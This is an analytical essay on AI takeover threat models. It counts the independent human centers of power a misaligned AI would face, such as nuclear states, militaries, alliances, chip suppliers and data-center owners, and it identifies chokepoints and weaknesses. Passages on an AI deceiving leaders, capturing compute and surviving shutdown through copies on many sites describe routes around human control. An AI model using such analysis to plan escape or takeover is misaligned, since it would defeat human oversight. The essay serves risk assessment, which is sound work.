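# How many independent centers of human power a misaligned AI would have to overcome

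## What counts as an independent center of power

An AI takeover is a hypothetical seizure of effectively all power, without human consent, by misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human interests. To take and keep control, these systems would have to deal with everyone who could stop them or later undo the takeover. That might include nuclear-armed governments, the companies that make advanced chips, or a population remote enough to escape the conflict and start again. Counting independent centers of power requires knowing how many such parties there are and how many of them are really separate from one another.

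*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that whether an AI system's bid for power succeeds depends on both the system's capability and the strength of the opposition. Counting centers of power helps estimate the strength of the opposition, but not the system's capability or how likely it is to make a bid. Carlsmith also gives a reason to count organized groups instead of people, which is that an AI system could far outperform the best individual workers and still fall short of the best human collectives, especially if those collectives have AI systems working for them.

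A center of power is a body or place that could resist an AI takeover, or rebuild after one, by its own decision and with its own resources.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not, from power to achieve one's ends, which is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Illegitimate power over others always has a victim, but people can gain power to achieve their ends without harming anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and options, and the patients gain options too. Bales applies this distinction to the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and every gain in power takes power from someone else. The argument is incomplete because the usual case for expecting AI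 systems to seek power concerns power to achieve ends, while only gains in power over others must take power from someone else.

AI systems can grow rich and capable without reducing the number of independent centers of power. A government that has fallen behind them in science still has its army and can cut the electricity to a data center. It stops counting as an independent center when AI systems gain control over what it does, or deprive it of the resources it would need to act against them. Bales explains that a power-seeking system might care whether people keep their power because people acting freely might shut it down or build a competing system. Those two abilities are a reasonable first description of what makes something a center of power.

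Disempowerment also comes in several forms. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build decent day-to-day lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. The sense that matters for the count is closest to permanent disenfranchisement, in which humanity can never again shape its own future, whether or not people survive. This standard is demanding because, as Bales describes it, humanity is not disenfranchised if even a single human dictator still shapes civilization. A world under one human tyrant would therefore not be disempowered in this sense, though it would be terrible for nearly everyone in it.

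A takeover is one route to that outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which AI steadily replaces human labor and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, and human influence over those systems weakens without an abrupt seizure of power. A count of centers is less directly relevant to that route, because a government that has slowly handed its decisions to AI may still be counted as an independent center.

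Carlsmith considers outcomes short of full takeover, in which people cannot remove a misaligned system, or are unwilling to do what removing it would require, and end up sharing power with it. Carlsmith calls this situation dire and doubts that it would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power. But humans would still hold some power in these cases, so an analyst should record them separately from full takeover.

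Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints that public debate tends to lump together. In human extinction, no humans remain alive. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people may survive but have permanently lost the ability to preserve or restore a viable civilization. In permanent human disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may remain numerous and prosperous. The endpoints can overlap, but evidence that AI could cause one does not establish that it could cause the others. They also argue that failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible, so a forecast of "disempowerment by 2100" needs an explanation of why people could not reverse it in 2150.

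Extinction is in most respects the easiest of these terms to define, since it means that every human dies, but studies differ on whether a few thousand survivors would still count. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer describes a project that counted only a complete wipeout of the species, and notes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, set the threshold at a population below 5,000, according to a footnote in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). If only 3,000 islanders survived, that would be extinction by the tournament's definition but not by that of Vermeer's team. The difference doesn't matter for most estimates, but it does for those that give weight to small isolated communities, and for the dispute over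 whether killing nearly everyone would be harder than disempowering them.

### Three tests for a center

Something belongs on the list if it has means that matter, decides for itself, and keeps working when the others fail.

Means can be weapons, chips, industry, knowledge or people, in quantities that could change how a takeover goes or what happens afterwards. How much is enough depends on the AI. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Below it, AI systems are too weak to gain power over humans, and above it they have little to fear from humans and little use for their labor. If a system were far enough above the zone, no human organization would have means that matter, so the count would be zero. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists, since any system able to overpower people might already be too capable to be affected by what they do. A count of centers is informative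 to the extent that human opposition makes a difference over some range of AI capability.

A center passes the test of deciding for itself if no other body on the list could order it to stand down and if it could act on its decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a society may keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to mobilize them, for instance when communications fail or nobody knows who has authority.

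Independence of failure is the hardest of the three to check. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that backups in general help only if they remain usable under the conditions that caused the original failure. Protections that look separate may rely on the same communications, infrastructure or sources of information, in which case an analyst learns more from their dependencies than from their apparent number. A center can pass only provisionally at this stage, because shared weaknesses show up when the centers are examined together.

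Consider a nuclear state, a province of that state, and a remote island.

A nuclear state has the strongest claim to being an independent center of power. Bales describes a scenario where humanity has sufficiently destructive weapons and a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would remain usable after a surprise attack. Even a purely self-interested AI system might then leave Earth to humans, because the risk of retaliation outweighs the value of the planet's resources. Carlsmith points out that AI systems may lack the "return address" that mutually assured destruction requires, and that they may keep backup copies of themselves. Warheads are therefore weaker evidence that a state has the means to resist an AI than that it could resist a human enemy. But a nuclear state also has police, engineers and legal authority over the computers on its territory, which would probably qualify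 it even if deterrence failed. Its leaders command its forces, so it decides for itself. Whether it would keep working while other states failed depends on how much software, communications and supply it shares with them.

A province may contain missile bases, ports and more industry than many countries have, but it isn't an independent center of power if the national government makes its decisions. The national government commands the missiles, so counting the province separately would count the same weapons twice. If the capital stopped communicating while the governor, local utilities and police carried on, the province would be deciding for itself. It probably wouldn't gain control of the missiles, but it would have farms, workshops and trained people, and would then count as an independent center.

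The island, if it governs itself and grows its own food, passes the two tests that the province has trouble with. But it has almost no means of stopping an AI system running on another continent, and being hard to reach does not make it able to resist. It may have people, skills and records that would be very valuable once the danger had passed. If the danger did not pass, the islanders might live undisturbed and even comfortably but have no say in what became of civilization, which in Bales's terms would make them disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

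### Resistance and rebuilding

The island and the province suggest that "center of power" covers two capacities, and each needs its own list of centers. Resistance capacity is the ability to stop or reverse a takeover while it is happening. Rebuilding capacity is the ability to restore industry, arms or AI after a defeat.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw a similar line between intervention, which limits a hazardous process under way, and preservation or recovery, which determines what remains possible afterwards. Their probability accounting shows where each capacity enters. In simplified notation:

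P(existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q) + r

p is the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints given that catastrophe, and r is the probability of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. If the catastrophe is a takeover that is seriously out of control, resistance mostly lowers p, though it can also raise Q by reversing a takeover that is already far along. The capacity to rebuild raises Q.

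Stronger resistance can make the world safer while lowering Q, the chance of recovery after a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p, the chance of catastrophe, is 10 percent and Q is 60 percent, so the catastrophe branch contributes 4 percentage points of risk. If stronger resistance prevents half of the catastrophes, mostly milder ones from which humanity would have recovered anyway, p falls to 5 percent and Q might fall to 40 percent. The branch then contributes 3 points. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect, which is a good reason not to judge a set of centers by its rebuilding capacity alone.

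A center may be able to resist a takeover but not help with recovery, or the reverse. A heavily armed state that imports its food, fuel, machine tools and chips could fight hard for a while, but it would struggle to restore much if it lost its suppliers. A self-sufficient farming region with a good technical college could not stop a takeover, but it could contribute to a recovery.

The value of that recovery depends on what happened to the AI. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup, with power-seeking AI systems, which would work to undermine human efforts against them. The ability to rebuild therefore matters most if the takeover has failed or the AI systems have stopped functioning. If they remain in control, survivors can rebuild only as much as the systems allow or fail to notice. Counting the island and each nuclear state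 as equivalent centers of power would hide this difference.

### Raw count and effective number

Even within one list, centers differ enormously in size. The raw count ignores this: it is the number of centers of one kind, each counted as one whatever its size. The effective number corrects for it. It is the number of equal-sized centers that would be as concentrated as the real ones, and it comes from a short formula:

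effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one center's share of the total, written as a fraction, and n is the raw count of centers. The sum of squared shares in the denominator is the probability that two randomly chosen units of capacity, such as two chips from the world's stock, belong to the same center. The same chip can be chosen twice. This probability is one in four with four equal centers and one in N with N equal centers, so its reciprocal is N.

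Two toy worlds show the difference:

| Shares of the total | Raw count | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25, 25, 25 and 25 percent | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent | 4 | 0.52 | about 1.9 |

Both worlds have four centers, but losing the largest center removes 70 percent of the total in the unequal world, compared with 25 percent in the equal one. Adding small centers barely raises the effective number. Splitting one of the 10 percent centers in half raises the raw count to five, but the effective number rises only from 1.92 to 1.94. The effective number cannot exceed about 2.04, which is 1 divided by 0.7 squared, however finely the remaining 30 percent is divided.

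The formula's result depends on which resource the shares measure. Warheads, soldiers and computing power would give different answers for the same countries. The formula also weights centers by size, which may be wrong where a single modest survivor would be enough, as might be true for preserving technical knowledge. In that case, a center with 10 percent of the total may be worth as much as one with 70 percent, and the raw count could be the better guide. The formula also doesn't account for a common cause, a single event or shared weakness that disables several centers at once, so four equal centers that all depend on one supplier still score 4.

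The estimate therefore starts with raw counts of states, militaries, chip factories, data centers, research communities and isolated regions, along with effective numbers where data on shares exist. It then corrects these figures for shared weaknesses. Next, it sets a threshold for the number or share of centers whose loss would amount to disempowerment, and compares that threshold with the reach needed to kill nearly everyone. Finally, it considers whether adding centers would lower or raise the risk.

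## Counting nuclear states and other militaries

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

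Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of stockpiled warheads and almost 86 percent of all warheads. The nine stockpiles have an effective number of about 2.8. Deployed warheads are more concentrated, with an effective number of about 2.5. Russia and the United States have 89 percent of them, and Pakistan, North Korea and Israel appear to have none.

These totals are becoming less certain. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the British and French governments no longer disclose the size of their arsenals. But an error of a few dozen warheads would hardly change the effective number, because the two largest arsenals mostly determine it. A more serious problem is that a state's ability to resist depends less on how many warheads it owns than on how many it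 could still fire after an attempt to destroy them.

### Forces built to survive a surprise attack

Nuclear states have spent decades making sure that no single strike could disarm them. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained the main methods in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and engineers design the boats to be quiet. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. The United States has no such trucks, but it has submarines, bombers, and missiles in hardened silos.

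An attacker has to destroy nearly all of these weapons at the same time. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of destroying each of ten submarines, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Against 20 submarines it is about 12 percent. Assuming independence favors the defender, since a new way of finding one submarine would probably work on others of the same class. But even one surviving submarine could do great damage. Winter-Levy noted that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

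States have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected signs that the national command had been destroyed.

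Most of this redundancy is within individual states. The 14 American missile submarines belong to one center of power because one president commands them all, but they make the United States far harder to disarm than counting it as one of nine nuclear states suggests. A British submarine whose commander has opened the letter of last resort is closer to being a separate center, at least until its supplies run out. Perimeter does not add a center, because it retaliates without a human decision.

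The nine states differ widely in how much of this protection they have. In the table below, the warhead and submarine figures come from Kristensen and Korda, and the last column is a rough grading based on their descriptions.

| State | Stockpiled warheads | Missile submarines | Second-strike force |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 13 | Large: submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers |
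| United States | 3,700 | 14 | Large: submarines, silos and bombers |
| China | 620 | 6 | Growing: submarines, mobile launchers and silos |
| France | 290 | 4 | Small, with most warheads assigned to submarines |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 4 | Small, entirely on submarines |
| India | 190 | 3 | New and thin at sea |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Thin: aircraft and land-based missiles |
| Israel | 90 | 5, possibly nuclear-armed | Uncertain |
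| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Thin: land-based missiles |

Five states have an established submarine force. Britain always keeps one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads, so its guaranteed second strike depends on a single vessel. China's submarines patrol almost continuously, but most Chinese warheads are stored apart from their missiles. India may have begun sending one submarine on occasional patrols with about 12 warheads, on missiles with a range of only 700 kilometers. Pakistan and North Korea have no operational sea-based weapons, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has produced a working warhead for an intercontinental missile.

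Missile submarines are more evenly spread among countries than warheads. The effective number of missile submarine fleets, leaving out Israel's, is about 4.4, compared with 2.8 for warhead stockpiles. Whether to weight forces by size depends on an old dispute among nuclear strategists, which Winter-Levy summarized for 80,000 Hours. The dominant view among academics is that the relative size of arsenals hardly matters once each side can be sure of retaliating, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. On this view, each secure force counts as one, which gives about five. US policy has long followed a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Size matters on that view, so the effective number is the better guide.

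North Korea has 0.6 percent of the world's stockpiled warheads and no submarine force. Yet the United States and South Korea have had little success in coercing it, despite a combined economic advantage that Winter-Levy put at a thousand to one. This is a reason to count states with small arsenals as full centers, at least against an opponent that fears retaliation.

### Whether AI will make these forces vulnerable

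Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to undermine a second strike: destroying the weapons, cutting off the communications that carry launch orders, and building defenses that can stop any remaining missiles. They expect AI to help with each but doubt it will make a disarming attack feasible unless progress is very fast. The attacker would have to succeed against every kind of force at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender responded. Many of the possible responses are cheap and simple, such as building decoys or covering roads with netting.

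They were least confident about cyberattacks on nuclear command. The American command network alone includes more than 150 systems, and some of them almost certainly have weaknesses. But states protect these networks heavily and build in backups, and an attacker cannot test its tools on the real network without risking discovery.

Submarine specialists are more confident. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond, partly because algorithms can extract only so much from noisy data, especially when the defender adds jamming and decoys. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home than in distant oceans, so they should help a navy protect its own submarines before they help it find other countries' submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum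 sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, offered a real improvement in detection, and that the improvement was gradual.

Neither finding applies equally to all nine states. Sanchez limits the conclusion to submarine forces that are "currently survivable." Stefanick explains that American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, while Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and rely on ships, aircraft and air defenses to protect them in waters near home. Their survival therefore depends on those forces continuing to work. India's small fleet is too new to have much of a record.

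*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming attacks have been too expensive to carry out, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to outspend the attacker ten to one. A country with a large AI lead would gain the advantage if it could build the interceptor for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, mainly by automating engineering and administrative work.

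A tenfold saving looks high on the evidence Pimpale gives. At two rocket companies, the direct cost of producing what they sell, including materials and physical labor, made up 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI eliminated all research and administration costs but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that components could become much cheaper, since much of their price reflects design and testing spread over few units. Even so, a threefold saving is easier to defend, and it would not reverse the ratio in the example.

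The disagreement is about whether the obstacles are physical or economic, and how quickly each side can adapt. Stefanick's limits on detection would hold however cheap sensors became, while the number of satellites or interceptors a country can afford could change a great deal. Forecasts such as "the next 20 years" also assume a certain pace of research, and Winter-Levy acknowledged that if AI advanced faster than states could respond, "windows of vulnerability" could open. Better analysis of intelligence a state already collects would be especially hard for its rivals to notice, whereas new satellites or missile defenses would be visible years in advance. A large AI lead could therefore leave some of the weaker arsenals temporarily vulnerable, even if submarines remained safe over the longer run.

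Weak second-strike forces might also lead states to hand more control to AI. Horowitz (2026) argues in the Texas National Security Review that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, though analysts assume it mainly helps with support work such as maintenance and training. If Horowitz is right, the states that are easiest to disarm also have the strongest reasons to automate, and each step toward automation makes it less clear that their leaders would still be deciding for themselves.

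All of these writers consider one state attacking another. A misaligned AI might have no cities to retaliate against and, in Carlsmith's phrase, no "return address." It might not need to destroy the weapons if it could deceive the people who give the orders. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) quotes Korda's warning that leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate information in a crisis. Adding submarines would not fix this weakness, which exists even without AI.

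Deterrence would work more normally if AI systems controlled one nuclear state and acted through it. They would then have territory, power plants and data centers to protect, and eight other nuclear-armed governments could still threaten them. Secure arsenals are therefore evidence that a takeover would have trouble spreading from one state to another, but weaker evidence that it could not begin.

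### How concentrated the world's militaries are

Of the world's approximately 195 states, 21 have no regular armed forces. Some of these, such as Costa Rica and Panama, have armed police or coast guards, and several rely on a larger country for defense, as Palau and the Marshall Islands rely on the United States. The other states have about 174 militaries, including those of the nine nuclear states.

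Few of these have enough resources to matter far beyond their borders. SIPRI (2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion. The United States spent $954 billion, China an estimated $336 billion and Russia an estimated $190 billion, together 51 percent of the total. Adding Germany and India brings the share to 58 percent. The top 15 spenders account for 80 percent and the top 40 for 94 percent, so the other militaries in SIPRI's data spent a little over $1 billion each on average.

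From these figures, the effective number of militaries is about 7.4. It depends largely on the American share. With the United States at a third of world spending, the effective number could not exceed about 9.2, however the rest was divided. Without the United States, the effective number of the remaining militaries would be about 17. But removing the American military would also remove a third of world spending, so the higher number would not mean that the world was better defended.

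Accounting rules can also change the result. SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor, and a sharp cut in US aid to other countries was the main reason American spending fell between 2024 and 2025. The American share fell by 4.3 percentage points. At the 2024 share, the effective number could not have exceeded about 7.2, so military power appears more dispersed in 2025 even though US forces did not shrink to match.

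The world spending total also omits North Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Venezuela and several others, because SIPRI has no usable figures for them. North Korea therefore adds nothing to the 7.4, even though it has about 60 nuclear warheads. And because SIPRI converts budgets at market exchange rates, a country with low wages can have a much larger share of the world's soldiers than of its military spending.

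Cheap weapons make military budgets a less reliable guide to fighting power. Ukraine spent $84.1 billion in 2025, less than half of what Russia spent, though this was 40 percent of Ukraine's economic output. According to Kristensen and Korda, Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers that year, leaving about 60 of some 67. Ukraine did this without nuclear weapons of its own, against the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Russia has also turned to large numbers of cheaper weapons, and SIPRI reports that drones have partly made up for its losses of aircraft and armored vehicles. Drones make smaller countries better able to fight, but armies that run them on the same AI models or cloud services may lose them at the same time.

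Budgets do not measure terrain or morale. Winter-Levy cited Vietnam and the war against the Taliban as cases in which the United States had unquestionable technological superiority and still lost after years of trying to impose its preferences. These cases are good reasons to doubt that the side with the most money or the best machines always wins. They are weaker evidence about an AI takeover, because mountains and determined fighters help most against an opponent that wants to govern the people who live there. AI systems that wanted only to keep their computers running might not try to control those areas.

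A military's location may matter more than its budget for stopping a takeover. An army of 10,000 soldiers could probably cut the electricity to a data center in its own country if its government noticed the danger and gave the order. A much larger army on another continent might have no good way to do it. The figure of 7.4 describes the ability to sustain a major war, so it probably understates how many governments could help stop a takeover early on. Each military in a country where AI systems run is worth counting as one center of power, however little it spends.

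### Whether an alliance is one center or many

NATO's 32 members accounted for 55 percent of world military spending in 2025. The alliance has a joint command structure, but its members control their own forces and can withhold them. One member, Iceland, has no regular military. The table below shows how much the count changes if the other 31 are treated separately.

| How NATO is counted | Raw count | Effective number |
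|---|---:|---:|
| Every member separately | about 174 | 7.4 |
| European members as one; the United States, Canada and Türkiye separately | about 147 | 5.9 |
| The whole alliance as one | about 144 | 3.1 |

Counting the United States and its European allies as one center barely changes the raw count but nearly halves the effective number. An analyst who reports only one figure should therefore explain how they treated alliances.

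Each NATO member is a separate center if the test is whether it decides for itself, since no ally can order its government to surrender or stand down. But many smaller members would find it hard to fight a long war without allied intelligence, transport and ammunition. It seems reasonable to count members separately in the opening days of a crisis, when what matters is who can refuse an order or shut something down, and to combine them when assessing who could fight for months.

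Nuclear weapons show the same difference between control and supply. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 100 to 120 American bombs are at airbases in five or six European countries. Some of the host countries have aircraft that could deliver them, but the bombs remain in American custody, so hosting them does not make Belgium or Italy a nuclear center. Russia has reportedly placed nuclear weapons in Belarus. If it has, Belarus is not a nuclear center either, as long as Russia keeps control of them.

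Britain is harder to classify because it draws its missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy and depends on an American program to extend their service life. But the British submarine at sea already carries its missiles, along with instructions written by a British prime minister. Britain is therefore independent of the United States for the length of a patrol, and probably for much longer, but not for decades, because it would eventually have to replace the missiles.

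In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, France and Britain agreed that their independent nuclear forces "can be coordinated," and they set up a joint steering group. Each still decides for itself, so they remain two centers. They acted partly because they doubted how reliable the United States would be under President Trump's second administration. Allies that trust each other less have reason to build forces they can use alone. Such forces would make the count of independent centers more accurate, though the loss of trust is bad for the alliance.

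### Insurgents and armed civilians

Armed groups outside government control also meet part of the definition. Al-Shabab, an Islamist group in Somalia, has gradually extended its control over parts of the country, even though SIPRI found that Somali military spending rose by 173 percent in ten years, to $199 million. Such groups make their own decisions, and those that rely on couriers, small arms and local food might keep operating after a digital network failure that paralyzed a modern army.

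Insurgent groups usually lack the means to affect anything far away. A group could deny an AI system the use of a valley or a mine, but it could not do much about computers in another country, and an AI system that didn't need the valley could ignore the group. Famous insurgent victories can be a poor guide to how such groups would fare against an AI system. North Vietnam was a state with a regular army and supplies from the Soviet Union and China, and American voters could grow tired of the war, whereas an AI system would not have to face an election. It makes sense to add an insurgent group to the list for resistance only if it operates near something the AI systems need.

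Armed civilians are weaker candidates for centers of power. Millions of people with rifles have great combined force but no way to decide together how to use it. They would become a center if a town council, a militia or a former army unit gave them leadership and a plan. Until then, they are better treated as a resource that an existing center could draw on, or that survivors could use to protect themselves while rebuilding.

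## Counting chip factories and data centers

Both sides in an AI takeover would want chip factories and data centers. People could use the computing power to run AI systems that detect and block hostile ones, to coordinate governments and armies, and later to help rebuild. The hostile systems would need the same kinds of chips just to run.

An enemy can also capture computing power intact and use it, which rarely happens with warheads or soldiers. Suppose people and hostile AI systems each control half of the world's AI computing power. If the AI systems destroy a fifth of the human half, people have 40 percent of the original total and the AI systems have 50 percent. If the AI systems capture that fifth instead, they have 60 percent. An analyst should therefore record whether a lost site has stopped working or is now being used by the other side.

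Few of these sites are centers of power by themselves. A data center's owner decides how to use it, and a government can overrule the owner. A chip factory needs several other factories to make a finished AI chip. Counting sites measures how much equipment could be lost, but counting the companies and countries that control them gives a better idea of how many separate decision-makers there are.

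### From 1,600 factories to a single supplier

SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), a database from the chip industry's trade association, lists 1,612 factories and production lines. About 150 of them are future projects that may never begin volume production, which leaves about 1,460. The total covers memory, analog and optical chips as well as processors. Some entries are single production lines, so the number of separate sites is probably lower.

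Very few of these factories can make the processors frontier AI depends on. According to Yole Group's market research report *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026*, only three companies can still compete at the leading edge: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that TSMC alone does about 90 percent of advanced fabrication.

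Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package. Leading-edge factories also need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of these machines.

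| What is counted | Raw count | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing factories and lines for all chips | about 1,460 | unknown |
| Companies competing at the leading edge | 3 | about 1.2 |
| Main makers of high-bandwidth memory | 3 | at most 3 |
| Main packager of leading AI chips | 1 | 1 |
| Makers of EUV machines | 1 | 1 |

Making a leading AI chip requires every production step, so the step with the fewest suppliers limits how many independent ways there are to make one. By these figures, there is only one way, and it depends on both TSMC and ASML.

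Other published shares make the industry look less concentrated because they measure different things. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports that TSMC took 69.9 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, with sales of $122.5 billion against Samsung's $12.6 billion. That gives an effective number of about 2 companies, but the revenue includes older kinds of chips. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Taiwan makes 62 percent of the most advanced processors, which puts the effective number of countries between 1.9 and 2.6. Most of the remaining advanced capacity is in South Korea, with smaller amounts in Japan and the United States. TSMC is building factories abroad, which adds places where production could continue without adding another company that knows how to make these chips.

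ASML's monopoly limits new factories more than existing ones, because chipmakers that already own its EUV machines could keep using them as long as they could get parts and expert maintenance. ASML shipped 44 of these machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML itself has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Most are probably replaceable, but any that are not would be further single points of failure.

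Processors are the step with the most slack. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. The rest went into other products, such as phones. If half of that production disappeared, the other half could in principle still supply every AI chip, whereas losing half of the packaging capacity would cut AI chip output almost in half. Samsung and Intel's combined 10 percent of advanced fabrication was nearly as much as the AI designers used that year. Before those two companies could take over, engineers would have to adapt designs made for TSMC's processes and find someone else to package the chips. Still, the processor step is less fragile than TSMC's 90 percent share suggests, at least if people have a year or two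 to adjust.

China has a partly separate chip supply chain. US export controls cut off Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, from TSMC, and its chips, which accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, now come from other factories. The Chinese supply chain is limited to an older generation of manufacturing processes and is short of memory. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American designer, in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. It makes sense to count China as a second center for chips, though its output is small and it still depends partly on imports.

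### Data centers, their owners and their governments

The world has thousands of data centers, most of which do not specialize in AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 5,000 outside China and more than 1,000 inside it. Its regional figures for the end of 2026 add up to about 111 gigawatts of capacity, with about half in the United States and a little over a fifth in China. The Chinese figure is the least certain, because published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

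Far fewer sites specialize in AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 of them, with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. Each site is one or more buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, with a shared operator or owner of the hardware, so a large campus counts once.

These 96 sites contain perhaps half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the share as 44 percent in September, when the database had 86 sites. The database's *Methodology* gives it as 46 percent by December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in sites smaller than 100 megawatts, which are harder to find.

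If the missing sites produce as much computing power per watt as the tracked ones, they have roughly 18 gigawatts between them. If none is larger than 100 megawatts, there must be at least about 180 of them. The ends of the confidence interval give minimums of 40 and 350. The full raw count is therefore likely to be in the hundreds.

The tracked sites differ in size, but none dominates. Epoch AI publishes the power of the largest few and the total, which together imply an effective number of tracked sites between about 27 and 49. Including the missing sites would raise that number. An attacker would have to reach many sites to destroy most AI computing power.

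Far fewer organizations own the equipment. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The effective number of owners is at most about 10, which would require the five to have equal shares and countless small owners to hold the rest.

The effective number of countries is still smaller, between 1.8 and 1.9, because about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China. For military spending, the effective number is 7.4, about four times as high. If the US government were deceived or captured, the other governments would together have authority over little more than a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

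The right number to use depends on what people need to do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the owner of a chip does not always control its daily use. A single site may therefore have an owner, a tenant, an electricity supplier and a government. Any of them could stop it, which makes each site easy to shut down for people who know that they should. But an AI system with copies in many places would survive until people had shut down every site where it could run. Having few owners helps, because five companies can agree on a shutdown faster than 500 can. Concentration can make regulation easier for the same reason.

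### China's share up close

Huawei's data center in Horinger is useful for judging how much China could do alone. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably contains. They concluded that it has about 113,000 working Huawei chips. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, but the H100 equivalent could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000.

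The Horinger site is probably one of the largest in China, yet it has only about 7 percent as much computing power as the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Chinese computing power also seems to be spread across many sites. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. That implies a total of about two million, of which Horinger has only about 4 percent.

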